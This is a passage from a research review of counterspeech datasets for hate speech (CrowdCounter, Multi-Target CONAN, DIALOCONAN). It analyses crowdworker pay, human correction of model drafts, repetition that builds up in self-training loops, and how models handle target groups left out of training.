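
The replies became clearly more diverse without becoming much more toxic. They were also slightly easier to read, despite being longer. Part of the gain in diversity comes from assigning strategies, since a joke, a question and a warning are bound to differ more than three replies written without an assigned strategy.

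The argument scores improved too, but 0.21 is still low. Leaving out facts probably kept the score down, because facts were the NGO operators' favourite strategy. The table doesn't include CONAN, so it doesn't show how close the crowdworkers came to the operators.

Training on CrowdCounter also made a model's replies more diverse. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small Google model, on about 2,000 pairs from each collection and tested it on other posts from the same collection. Its replies scored 0.69 for diversity on Gab, 0.68 on Reddit and 0.85 on CrowdCounter, almost the same as the human replies. They overlapped least with the reference answers on CrowdCounter, as one would expect if varied replies are harder to predict.

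The workers also seem to have relied heavily on the instructions. The team listed the five most distinctive words for each strategy. For questions, these are "comment", "wonder", "make", "facts" and "vague", which all appear in a single example shown to the workers, where someone calls a comment vague and asks for facts. For warnings, the list includes "online", "permanent", "choose" and "banned". The workers saw one example warning that online communication is permanent and that users should choose their words carefully, and another warning that the user might be banned.

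So the workers seem to have replaced one stock reply with several. The humour list looks similar, although its words do not come from the examples. It contains "hatred", "solve", "wow", "poverty" and "homelessness", probably because workers kept making the same joke about hatred solving the world's problems. Word lists can't show how many replies are near-copies, but they suggest that a larger and more varied set of examples would be an easy improvement.

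### Ten cents a reply

CrowdCounter paid workers 20 cents for the pilot test and $1 for each completed job of ten posts, or about ten cents per reply. Wages for the whole collection came to around $340. Qian and colleagues don't report what they paid.

CrowdCounter paid ten cents a reply, so a worker who spent eight minutes on each one, as CONAN's operators did, would earn 75 cents an hour. *ArgBench* (2026), a test of how well language models argue, paid $15 an hour to people who judged counterarguments on sensitive topics. To earn that much from CrowdCounter, a worker would have to read a post, think of an answer and type about 20 words in 24 seconds, which leaves no time to look up a source. This pay rate rewards workers for having a few sentences ready, whatever their ability.

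The two teams report very little about who wrote the responses. Qian's 926 workers had to be in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and clients had to have approved more than 95 per cent of their earlier work. Saha and colleagues required over 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 93 per cent. Neither team gives the workers' age, gender or education, all of which were recorded for CONAN, or says how many belonged to the groups under attack. These details matter because people's background and experience affect how they react to hate speech and what they write in reply, as Bonaldi and colleagues point out.

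Other studies give a rough idea of who works on Mechanical Turk. Dinkar and colleagues note that 94 per cent of the workers in Mun and colleagues' survey had come across hate speech online and 70 per cent had at some time responded to it. In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024), 54 per cent of the workers who rated replies were women, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only 13 workers. Crowdworkers may therefore know hate speech quite well from their own lives, but they lack training in how to answer it.

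Even at these prices, crowdworkers now compete with language models. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) labelled thousands of posts by hand but found that writing the replies by hand would take too long, so it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write them, with examples from 500 samples that people had prepared.

### Lack of training or a poor task?

CrowdCounter is good evidence that the way the task is set up affects the replies, since untrained workers wrote more varied ones under different rules. Saha and colleagues changed the posts, the selection of workers, the strategies and the checks all at once, so the dataset cannot show which change helped. Removing slur-heavy posts might account for much of the gain in argument scores.

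The workers' ability matters too. Everyone who took the pilot test had the same task, and more than half failed. Some may have failed because they didn't try very hard for 20 cents.

When workers added strategies of their own choice, they apparently preferred warnings, which NGO operators hardly ever used in CONAN. If the team assigned the six strategies equally often, each would account for about 570 replies. In the finished dataset, 980 replies are labelled as warnings and only 664 as humour, so workers would have added some 400 warnings but fewer than 100 jokes.

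Bonaldi and colleagues describe a common procedure for training non-experts, who read NGO guidelines, study replies by experts, practise, and discuss disagreements with an expert. The training takes two to four weeks, far longer than a crowdworker spends on a set of instructions, but it suggests that a good part of the NGO operators' skill can be taught. Several teams have used such training to prepare people to correct model drafts.

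A task can also give writers some of the information they lack. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) describes work by Furman and colleagues, who marked the conclusion and the justification in hateful tweets and found that models given these annotations produced better counterspeech. Crowdworkers who could see which claim to answer might also be less tempted to complain about the tweet's wording.

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give operators and crowdworkers the same posts, instructions and hourly pay, which neither Qian's team nor Saha's did. From the evidence so far, I suspect the task explains most of the monotony, because new rules reduced it so much. Lack of training and knowledge probably explains more of the weak argument, since CrowdCounter's rules covered what kind of reply to write but not the groups the workers were defending.

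## Multi-Target CONAN: model drafts corrected by people

The group behind CONAN, at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, had too few good writers, so from 2020 it used GPT-2 to write first drafts and asked trained people only to correct them, which is much quicker than writing from scratch. But the drafts were more repetitive than expert writing, and became even more repetitive when the group retrained the model on the corrected drafts.

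### Drafts for five operators

When Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on CONAN, the model kept generating after its first reply, producing more hateful texts, each with its own reply. The team removed the first reply and kept the rest, which gave them 2,700 new pairs without anyone having to write or search for more hate speech.

Many of the drafts were useless or harmful. One hateful text said that Europe is civilised and Muslims should not stay there. The draft reply called this a misunderstanding, then added that Muslims "cannot excel at anything".

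The team therefore tested ways to sort the drafts before an NGO operator saw them. Three non-experts scored the drafts from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good), and each draft got two scores. A loose filter passed drafts that got at least 1 from both scorers, and a strict filter passed those that got at least 2 from both. The team also trained a classifier to sort the drafts, which was about 75% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad pairs.

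Five operators then reviewed 80 pairs each, which covered about 100 pairs for each filtering method. They accepted each pair, corrected it if that was easy, or discarded it. The figures for unaided writing come from CONAN.

| | Unaided writing | All drafts | Loose filter | Classifier | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert seconds per usable pair | 480 | 76 | 72 | 68 | 49 |
| Non-expert seconds per draft passed | – | – | 215 | – | 703 |
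| Share of drafts passed to operators | – | 100% | 33% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of these that operators kept | – | 45% | 54% | 63% | 72% |
| Repetition rate | 2.72 | 3.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 5.70 |
| Novelty | – | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Unfiltered model drafts cut the operators' time per usable pair from 480 seconds to 76, even though the operators discarded more than half of the drafts they read. Strict filtering cut the time to 49 seconds.

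However, the strict filter takes up a lot of other people's time. Each draft needed two scores of 35 seconds each, and only about one draft in ten passed, so each passing draft required 703 seconds of scoring. Adding the operator's 49 seconds gives 752, well above the 480 that an operator needs to write a reply alone.

Even 752 is too low, because operators discarded 28 per cent of the drafts that passed. The scoring time per usable pair is therefore

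$$\frac{703}{0.72}\approx 976\ \text{seconds}$$

and the whole process takes about 17 minutes. Compared with giving operators every draft, the strict filter uses 36 seconds of non-expert time for each second of expert time it saves. A project with cheap labour and hardly any experts might accept that.

The loose filter is harder to justify. It saved the operators four seconds a pair and raised the share they kept from 45 to 54 per cent. With about 100 pairs in each group, that increase could easily be due to chance. Judging by these figures, the filter also discarded around 60 per cent of the drafts that operators could have used.

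Both filters made the collection more repetitive. The non-experts agreed most easily on replies that fit almost anything, such as a bare denial or "How can you say this about an entire faith?" After strict filtering, the repetition rate was even higher than the 4.83 of the crowdsourced replies.

The classifier was probably the most efficient option, since it needed no scoring time once trained. Versions that rarely passed a bad pair also tended to favour generic replies like "Evidence please?", so the team chose one that made more mistakes but let through a wider range of replies.

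### How much of a draft people change

To measure the operators' corrections, the team used the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which comes from machine translation:

$$\text{HTER}=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}+\text{shifts}}{\text{words in the corrected text}}$$

The first three terms count edits to single words, while a shift moves a run of words to another place. HTER is roughly the share of a text that someone has edited. It is 0 for an untouched draft and exceeds 1 if there are more edits than words.

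For example, GPT-2 wrote "Being gay is not a problem, it is about orientation." A reviewer changed the ending to "being homophobic is". That takes four edits, three substitutions and one deletion. The corrected reply has nine words, so the HTER is 4/9 ≈ 0.44.

Researchers usually treat 0.4 as the point at which correcting a text takes as much effort as rewriting it. The threshold is only a rough guide here because it comes from a study of translation, where the original text determines what the result has to say. The nine-word example exceeds it, even though the correction probably took a few seconds.

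In the 2020 experiment, HTER was between 0.1 and 0.2 regardless of how the team filtered the drafts. The operators had instructions to discard any draft that needed a complete rewrite, so they corrected only those that were easy to fix.

### Smaller savings in later studies

The 2020 team did not time the same operators on both writing and correcting, and CONAN's eight minutes probably include pauses. Later work suggests a smaller saving. For CATCH-ME, Bonaldi and colleagues timed one group of experts on both tasks. Correcting dialogues drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini took 96 seconds a message and writing from scratch took about 235, a saving of 59 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in 2020.

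The newer model did not remove the repetition either. Corrected dialogues had a repetition rate of 4.3, against 2.5 for those that experts wrote by hand. The team also tried an interactive method, with a fine-tuned Llama model offering several versions of each message as the dialogue went along. This was slower and more repetitive, at 165 seconds a message and a repetition rate of 7.9.

Correcting drafts may not save time if they contain facts that someone has to check. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) asked 23 NGO operators and fact-checkers to correct 324 replies that GPT-4o mini had based on fact-checking articles and NGO reports. The participants left 40 per cent of the replies unchanged, yet they averaged eight minutes a reply, as long as CONAN's operators took to write one. They spent part of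 that time marking the passages that supported each reply, which CONAN's operators did not have to do.

People who correct drafts also tend to keep some of the model's recurring phrases. GPT-4o mini often wrote "it's important to recognize". NGO operators generally cut the phrase, but the fact-checkers more often left it in. Martone and colleagues suggest that the fact-checkers noticed it less because it was rarer in the other drafts they had corrected.

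### Retraining on the corrected drafts

In 2021, Fanton and colleagues built Multi-Target CONAN by running the method in a loop. They wanted to cover hate speech against groups besides Muslims, and hoped the model would write better drafts if it learned from people's corrections.

They started with the 880 pairs that 20 NGO experts had written for the project. These covered nine targets: disabled people, Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, overweight people, people of colour, Roma and women. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on the pairs and gave its drafts to three student interns.

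The students had two weeks of the usual training for non-experts, which included reading all 880 pairs and 100 examples of an expert's corrections. They could approve, correct or discard each draft pair. They also had to check any facts and record the target.

Once the students had 620 usable pairs, the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all the pairs collected so far. Three more rounds of 500 pairs brought the total to 3,000. The prompt contained only the marker that opens a hateful text, so the model generated the target and the accusation as well as the reply.

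Some corrections mattered a great deal. The draft reply to a hateful text blaming Jews for the 9/11 attacks said that Muslims had committed them. A student changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists" because the draft had defended one group by blaming another. Another draft claimed that hate crimes had fallen since 2014, and the corrected reply says that hate crimes against queer people had almost doubled.

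### Four rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written share of training pairs | 100% | 59% | 44% | 35% |
| Drafts accepted unchanged | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Drafts accepted after correction | 35.8% | 34.0% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| Drafts discarded | 62.7% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 39.0% |
| HTER of accepted pairs | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Novelty against all earlier pairs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
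| Repetition rate | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.88 | 7.96 |
| Imbalance between targets (0 = equal) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

In the first round, the students had to read 268 drafts for every 100 they kept, but by the fourth they had to read only 164. They also changed less of each draft. This was only partly because they left more drafts untouched, since HTER also fell among the pairs they corrected, from 0.46 to 0.33.

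But the drafts that needed no correction were often dull. The students described them as short and rather stereotyped, for example "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Such replies are acceptable responses to many hateful texts, but repeating them adds little to a dataset.

Novelty fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 when measured against the original 880 pairs. The fall looks larger when measured against the growing collection, because a larger collection is more likely to contain something similar to a new text.

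The repetition rate more than doubled, and it is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Most of the repetition was in the hateful texts, which had a rate of 15.6 in the fourth round, while the rate for the replies rose from 2.4 to 5.7. The model was therefore drafting replies to a narrowing set of accusations, which limits what a later model can learn from them.

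The range of targets also narrowed. Muslims were the target in more than half the pairs in the fourth round, while pairs about Jews, migrants and disabled people became steadily rarer. Fanton and colleagues expected further rounds to be even less balanced.

### Why the loop narrowed

Other researchers have seen similar losses when training a model on its own output. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) reports that vocabulary and sentence structure became less varied over six rounds of such training on three writing tasks. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) explain that a model tends to learn frequent patterns too well and rare ones badly, so its output contains fewer rare patterns than its training data did. The next model is then trained on that output, and the effect can show within a few rounds.

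Human selection can add to this. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which people pick their favourite from several outputs and the next model learns from the picks. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ in round $t$, and let $r(x)$ measure how much people like it. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, the probability in the next round is

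$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The denominator is the average of $e^{r}$ over the current outputs. Outputs that people like more than average become more common and the others rarer, until only the best-liked ones are left.

Accepting or discarding drafts has the same effect, with the chance of acceptance in place of $e^{r(x)}$. Suppose that a fifth of a model's drafts are generic, and that reviewers accept 80 per cent of the generic drafts but only 40 per cent of the specific ones. If each new model learns only from the accepted drafts and copies their proportions exactly, the result is:

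| Round | Generic drafts | Drafts accepted overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 2 | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% |

The acceptance rate rises by half even though the model writes neither kind of reply any better. Some of the rise in Multi-Target CONAN may have the same cause, given what the students said about the drafts they left unchanged. Real improvement probably explains some of it too, since the model had nearly three times as many training pairs in the fourth round as in the first.

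Keeping original data in the training set limits the drift. In the toy example, if half of every training set remains expert-written and one in five of those expert replies is generic, the generic share settles at about 37 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every round includes real data, the model's output stays within a fixed distance of the original distribution.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that people's tastes may drift towards whatever the model produces. They show that if such a loop uses only selected output, an item that starts far enough ahead eventually takes over completely. If each round also includes enough original data, the loop settles on the same mixture wherever it started. The growing share of pairs about Muslims looks like an early stage of such a takeover.

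The real loop was less extreme than these models because the students rewrote parts of the drafts and the team kept all the earlier pairs. Even so, the experts' share of the training data fell to about a third. The team could have kept it higher without using more of the experts' time by repeating the 880 expert pairs in each training set, but did not try this.

### Four attempts at repair

Fanton and colleagues instead changed how they trained and prompted the model. They ran four more rounds side by side, each starting from the same 3,000 pairs and adding 500:

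- For the "outside prompts" version, they took statements from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts in which annotators had spelled out the implied prejudice. They used the same number of statements for each target.
- For the "target labels" version, they put the target's name in the marker that opens a hateful text, so that they could request pairs about a particular group.
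- For the "argument training" version, they first trained GPT-2 on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debate website, and then on the counterspeech pairs. They prompted it with hateful texts already in the dataset.
- For the "combined" version, they used the Kialo training, the target labels and the outside statements together.

In all four versions, the students saw only the first five pairs from each stretch of model output, which also helped to balance the targets.

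| | Round 4 | Outside prompts | Target labels | Argument training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Accepted after correction | 50.1% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 56.1% | 66.2% |
| HTER | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Novelty against all earlier pairs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Repetition rate, whole pairs | 7.96 | 5.49 | 5.99 | 5.47 | 5.59 |
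| Repetition rate, replies only | 5.69 | 4.43 | 4.52 | 4.13 | 4.43 |
| Imbalance between targets | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Every version reduced repetition and spread the pairs more evenly across targets. Three brought the imbalance back to about 2.2, the level in the experts' own pairs. Target labels helped least with both problems, perhaps because they added no new material.

Argument training gave the least repetitive replies. Its low novelty score is misleading because the team reused old hateful texts as prompts. The combined version had the highest acceptance rate, at 70 per cent.

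But the students had to correct more of the drafts, and HTER rose in all four versions, though it stayed below 0.4. The extra work seems reasonable if the drafts that needed no correction had mostly been clichés.

The repairs improved the replies less than the hateful texts. The replies' novelty rose only from 0.737 to between 0.741 and 0.745. Their repetition rate fell, undoing a third to a half of its rise since the first round.

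It is also hard to tell which changes helped. For comparison, the team extended the trend from earlier rounds rather than running an ordinary fifth round. All four versions included some way of balancing the targets, so better balance may also explain part of the fall in repetition.

Debate data contains plenty of disagreement but doesn't teach a model which values a reply has to respect, so the model still needed counterspeech pairs. In a side experiment, GPT-2 trained on the Kialo arguments alone answered a call to kill all Jews by suggesting alternatives, such as converting them to another religion. No NGO would post that reply, even though it opposes the killing.

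### What the 5,003 pairs contain

The finished dataset has 5,003 pairs, all in English.

| Target | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1,335 | 26.7% |
| Migrants | 957 | 19.1% |
| Women | 662 | 13.2% |
| LGBT+ people | 617 | 12.3% |
| Jews | 594 | 11.9% |
| People of colour | 352 | 7.0% |
| Disabled people | 220 | 4.4% |
| Other | 266 | 5.3% |

Multi-Target CONAN covers a far broader range of targets than CONAN, but pairs about Muslims still outnumber those about disabled people by six to one. Roma and overweight people had their own categories at the start but ended up under "other".

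Guerini's repository describes the dataset as expert-based, which is fair if it means that experts wrote the first examples and trained people checked the rest. NGO experts wrote only 880 of the pairs, or 18 per cent. The acceptance rates suggest that the students went through about 8,000 drafts to collect the others. The repository labels each pair with its round, so researchers can select only the expert-written pairs or leave out the repetitive fourth round.

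GPT-2 also drafted pairs about groups that had no category of their own, such as Black women and "muggleborns", a persecuted group in the *Harry Potter* novels. These examples are anecdotal, and experiments with held-out targets better test whether a model can answer hate speech against an unfamiliar group.

### DIALOCONAN: from pairs to dialogues

Hateful users on social media often answer back, and a dataset of pairs has no examples of what to write next. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the method to invented dialogues of four, six or eight messages. Two NGO operators with over ten years' experience wrote 222 of them as a starting point.

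The team then produced draft dialogues in 19 ways, and three trained interns corrected them. Seven methods joined pairs from Multi-Target CONAN, six paraphrased the replies in existing dialogues, and six used a model to generate whole conversations.

| | Expert dialogues | Joined pairs | Paraphrased replies | Generated dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages deleted | – | 12% | not allowed | 41% |
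| Messages moved | – | 18% | not allowed | 2% |
| HTER | – | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Repetition rate before correction | – | 9.1 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Repetition rate after correction | – | 5.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Average words per message | 25.9 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 19.9 |

Joining pairs took the least correction because people had already checked every reply. The interns mostly adjusted the hateful messages so that each one responded to the reply before it.

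When the team joined pairs at random, the interns deleted 12 per cent of the messages. Choosing each hateful message for its similarity to the previous reply lowered the share to between 8 and 11 per cent. Matching the hateful messages to each other by keyword raised it to 21 per cent, and in some of the resulting dialogues a user kept repeating the same statement.

Paraphrasing produced the most varied wording, but the arguments stayed the same. Bonaldi and colleagues recommend it mainly for teams that have no existing pairs to join.

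Generating whole dialogues was the most laborious method. The interns deleted 50 to 85 per cent of the messages generated by models trained only on the 222 expert dialogues. Adding the corrected dialogues from the joining stage to the training data reduced this to between 17 and 39 per cent. Some mistakes could not have happened with single pairs. In one dialogue, the model put a hateful message in the operator's turn and counterspeech in the hateful user's.

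The DIALOCONAN dataset has 3,059 dialogues with 16,625 messages. Its six main targets each account for 15 to 19 per cent of the dialogues, so they are much more balanced than in Multi-Target CONAN. A senior NGO expert read a random sample and approved all of it, though the team accepts that operators might have produced better dialogues by writing everything themselves.

The two operators who wrote the first 222 dialogues had to produce both the hate speech and the counterspeech. Despite their experience, they found this very frustrating and complained of "repeating over and over again the same hateful content". Model drafts spare experts most of that work, which may matter as much to an NGO as the time saved.

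## Tests on target groups left out of training

An NGO that answers hate speech against Roma people will find hardly any pairs of hate speech and counterspeech about them, since even Multi-Target CONAN puts Roma in its small "other" category. It would have to rely on a model trained on pairs about other groups. In the experiments so far, such models' replies to hate speech against a new target were still polite, but they were vaguer and sometimes defended the wrong group.

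To measure this, researchers can compare a model trained without one target with a model that saw it. For a held-out target $g$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(g)=\text{score}_g(\text{trained with }g)-\text{score}_g(\text{trained without }g)$$

where $\text{score}_g$ is the average score on one fixed set of hateful texts about $g$. Both models should also have the same number of training pairs, because a model may do worse simply from having less data. None of the experiments below meets both conditions, so their losses are approximate.

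A held-out target group is new to the model only as a subject of counterspeech, because GPT-2's pretraining data already included plenty of web text about Muslims and women.

### Five models and four ways of choosing words

Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, first compared five models to pick one for the held-out test. GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 built for conversation, continue a text word by word. BART and T5 process the whole input before generating text. BERT is designed to analyse text rather than generate it, so the team joined two copies of it into a text generator.

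Each model was fine-tuned on 4,003 pairs from Multi-Target CONAN and tested on 500 others. Two trained annotators then rated replies to 200 hateful texts from 1 to 5 for suitableness and specificity. Suitableness covers how relevant a reply is and how well it follows NGO guidelines, while specificity covers how closely its arguments answer the particular text.

| | BART | GPT-2 | DialoGPT | BERT | T5 |
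|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitableness | 3.79 | 3.56 | 3.39 | 3.14 | 2.87 |
| Specificity | 2.55 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.40 |
| Annotators would use it | 84% | 80% | 77% | 72% | 64% |
| Best of the five replies | 27% | 27% | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| Repetition rate | 20.7 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 |

BART's replies were the most usable but also very repetitive, and its fluent sentences sometimes repeated the accusation as fact. In response to a hateful text describing Islam as violent, BART generated a statement that most Muslims are peaceful, followed by a question about how anyone could say this about "a religion that promotes terror and war". BERT often reused phrases such as "they are our brothers and sisters", whichever group was under attack.

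The results also depend on the decoding method, which is the rule for turning the model's word probabilities into a text. Beam search looks for the most probable reply as a whole. Top-k picks each word at random from the 40 most probable, and top-p from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 0.92. The team also combined the two. For GPT-2, the choice made a large difference:

| | Beam search | Top-k | Top-p | Top-k and top-p |
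|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitableness | 4.31 | 3.04 | 3.44 | 3.49 |
| Specificity | 2.50 | 3.15 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Annotators would use it | 88% | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| Repetition rate | 23.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Each column is based on only about 50 replies, but the pattern makes sense because the most probable reply would usually fit many hateful texts. Such a reply is rarely wrong or specific.

Tekiroğlu and colleagues chose GPT-2 with top-k decoding for the held-out test because they cared most about new and specific replies. An NGO that wanted safe drafts might have chosen beam search instead.

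All these scores somewhat overstate how well the models would perform in real use. The models wrote five replies to each text with each decoding method, and the team kept the one closest to the dataset's reference reply, which an operator answering a new post would not have.

### Five held-out targets

The team took 600 pairs for each of the five largest targets: Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women. They added 729 pairs about people of colour, disabled people and other groups, and kept these pairs in the training data throughout. They then trained five copies of GPT-2, each time leaving out the pairs about a different one of the five largest targets.

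ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a reply and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU-1 compares single words, and BLEU-4 compares sequences of up to four. Higher scores mean more overlap.

| Held-out target | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 0.161 | 0.184 | 0.0035 | 0.718 |
| LGBT+ people | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.0055 | 0.718 |
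| Migrants | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.0038 | 0.720 |
| Muslims | 0.174 | 0.193 | 0.0059 | 0.712 |
| Women | 0.176 | 0.199 | 0.0068 | 0.729 |
| None (first experiment) | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.0153 | 0.702 |

In the test that left out Muslims, the model trained on 3,129 pairs: 600 each about Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants and women, plus the 729 others. It then wrote five replies to each of the 600 anti-Muslim texts, and the team scored the best of each five. Compared with the first experiment, ROUGE-L was 11 per cent lower, BLEU-1 15 per cent lower and BLEU-4 61 per cent lower. The model still used many of the same single words as the reference replies, but far fewer of the same phrases.

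Some of that drop has causes other than the missing target. The model in the first experiment had 28 per cent more training pairs, and its test set mixed all the targets together. Overlap is also a poor measure of quality, since a good reply can use different words from the reference. Most of the references began as GPT-2 drafts, which probably raises every score in the table.

Novelty rose slightly, by one to three points, for all five targets. Tekiroğlu and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar hateful texts lead GPT-2 to new arguments. But a reply about Muslims is bound to contain words that are rare in training data with no pairs about Muslims, so the rise may reflect vocabulary alone.

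### One related target or overall similarity?

Overlap scores were highest for Muslims and women, and the team suspected that a related target in the training data had helped. They used novelty again to measure how much the reference replies for each held-out target differed from the training replies for each of the other targets. A lower novelty score means more shared words.

| Held-out target | Closest target in training | Second closest |
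|---|---|---|
| Jews | Muslims (0.775) | LGBT+ people (0.781) |
| LGBT+ people | Muslims (0.770) | Women (0.771) |
| Migrants | Muslims (0.769) | Jews (0.780) |
| Muslims | Jews (0.761) | Migrants (0.764) |
| Women | LGBT+ people (0.763) | Muslims (0.776) |

Across the five targets, the distance to the closest target had a strong negative correlation with the overlap scores, averaging −0.889. When the team measured the distance to all the training data except the closest target, the correlation weakened to −0.416. They concluded that one closely related target matters more than general similarity to the training data. They also argued that people can tell in advance which target will help, because Muslims and Jews are both religious groups, and hate speech against both women and LGBT+ people is about gender.

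This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With only five targets, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.03 for the first correlation and from −0.95 to 0.74 for the second, so the two correlations could easily be the same.

Similarity between groups also doesn't help in both directions, though it should. The training data included 600 pairs about Muslims for the model tested on Jews and 600 about women for the model tested on LGBT+ people, yet these two models had the lowest ROUGE-L scores. For Muslims, the closest target is only 0.003 ahead of the next, and migrants are not a religious group. The reference replies about Muslims are also the most repetitive of the five sets, which makes them easier to match by chance, as the team acknowledges.

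Most importantly, the team only recalculated the distances and did not retrain any model without the closest target. A direct test would be to train one model without data on Muslims and Jews and another without data on Muslims and women, then compare their replies to anti-Muslim texts. Until someone does this, an NGO working on a new target group has some reason to look for pairs about a similar group, but little reason to discard the other pairs.

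### Polite but vague

In that study, people did not rate the replies to held-out targets. Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with seven annotators in *Weigh Your Own Words*. They defined suitableness more narrowly, as whether a reply followed guidelines on style and tone, such as not being abusive. They used beam search and contrastive search, a decoding method that discourages repetition.

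| | Suitableness, seen targets | Suitableness, held-out | Specificity, seen targets | Specificity, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive search | 3.46 | 3.45 | 2.62 | 2.18 |
| Beam search | 3.68 | 3.52 | 2.60 | 2.10 |

Tone hardly changed, while specificity fell by 0.44 with one method and 0.50 with the other. This is the best evidence that a model can transfer a polite tone to a new target group more easily than it can transfer relevant arguments.

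That is not surprising, because the training pairs share features across target groups. In their guidelines, NGOs ask for the same tone whichever group is under attack, and "Do you have any evidence for this?" works against almost any accusation. Other stock replies suit only some groups. The one from Fanton and colleagues, "you cannot say this about an entire religion", could defend Jews as well as Muslims, but not women. In the 2022 comparison, four of the five models answered the claim that Islam is violent by saying that the vast majority of Muslims are peaceful. Even with "women" in place of "Muslims", that reply would not counter the claim that women are childlike.

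An earlier experiment used even more limited training data. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021), in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, trained several models only on CONAN's pairs about Muslims. They tested them on 50 anti-Muslim texts and on 144 new texts that attacked women, Jews, gay people or ethnic groups. Three operators from Stop Hate UK rated the replies from 1 to 5 for suitableness, meaning how well each reply suited the hateful text.

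| | Suitableness, Muslims | Suitableness, new targets | Informativeness, Muslims | Informativeness, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 2.65 | 1.47 | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| GPT-2 | 2.67 | 2.26 | 2.16 | 1.92 |
| GPT-2 with supplied passages | 3.02 | 2.51 | 2.35 | 2.29 |

The network trained from scratch mostly repeated replies from its training data. This worked as well as GPT-2 on anti-Muslim texts but failed badly on texts about other groups. GPT-2 did better on those, presumably because its pretraining had included text about them, but it could still defend the wrong group. For example, it answered a claim that Jewishness is inherited through blood with a polite, coherent statement that Muslims are not different from non-Muslims because of their faith.

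Training on several targets probably reduces this kind of mistake, because the model then has to take the group's name from the hateful text. A model trained only on CONAN can learn to make every reply about Muslims.

### Attempts to make the replies more specific

Chung and colleagues supplied one version of GPT-2 with passages from news and Wikipedia articles along with each hateful text. On new targets, the passages raised informativeness from 1.92 to 2.29, slightly above plain GPT-2's score on texts targeting Muslims. In the example about Jewishness, this version replied that the notion of race is a generalisation based on ignorance, which at least addresses the claim.

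However, an expert had written reference replies from these passages, so every passage was known to be useful. A system for a new target would have to find such material itself. Facts alone are also not enough, since another model, XNLG, copied long stretches of the passages and scored 4.10 for informativeness but only 1.88 for suitableness.

Bonaldi and colleagues tried to solve the problem during training instead. They suspected that GPT-2's attention, the weight each earlier word has when the model processes the next one, was too high for the name of the group and too low for the accusation. In 200 older replies, specificity was higher when attention was more evenly spread, with a correlation of 0.42.

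They therefore changed the training objective to reward even attention:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{LM}-\alpha\,\bar{H},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the usual loss minimised in training, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that word $i$ gives to word $j$. $H_i$ is the entropy of those shares, $\bar{H}$ is its average, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $\bar{H}$ in the objective. If a word gives 70 per cent of its attention to "migrants" and 10 per cent to each of three other words, $H_i$ is 0.94. An even split over the four words gives 1.39, so the objective favours the even split.

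A second method steered a fixed share of attention towards a list of words that name the groups or express stereotypes about them, such as "steal".

| Specificity on held-out targets | Contrastive search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.18 | 2.10 |
| Even attention | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| Attention to listed words | 2.25 | 2.13 |

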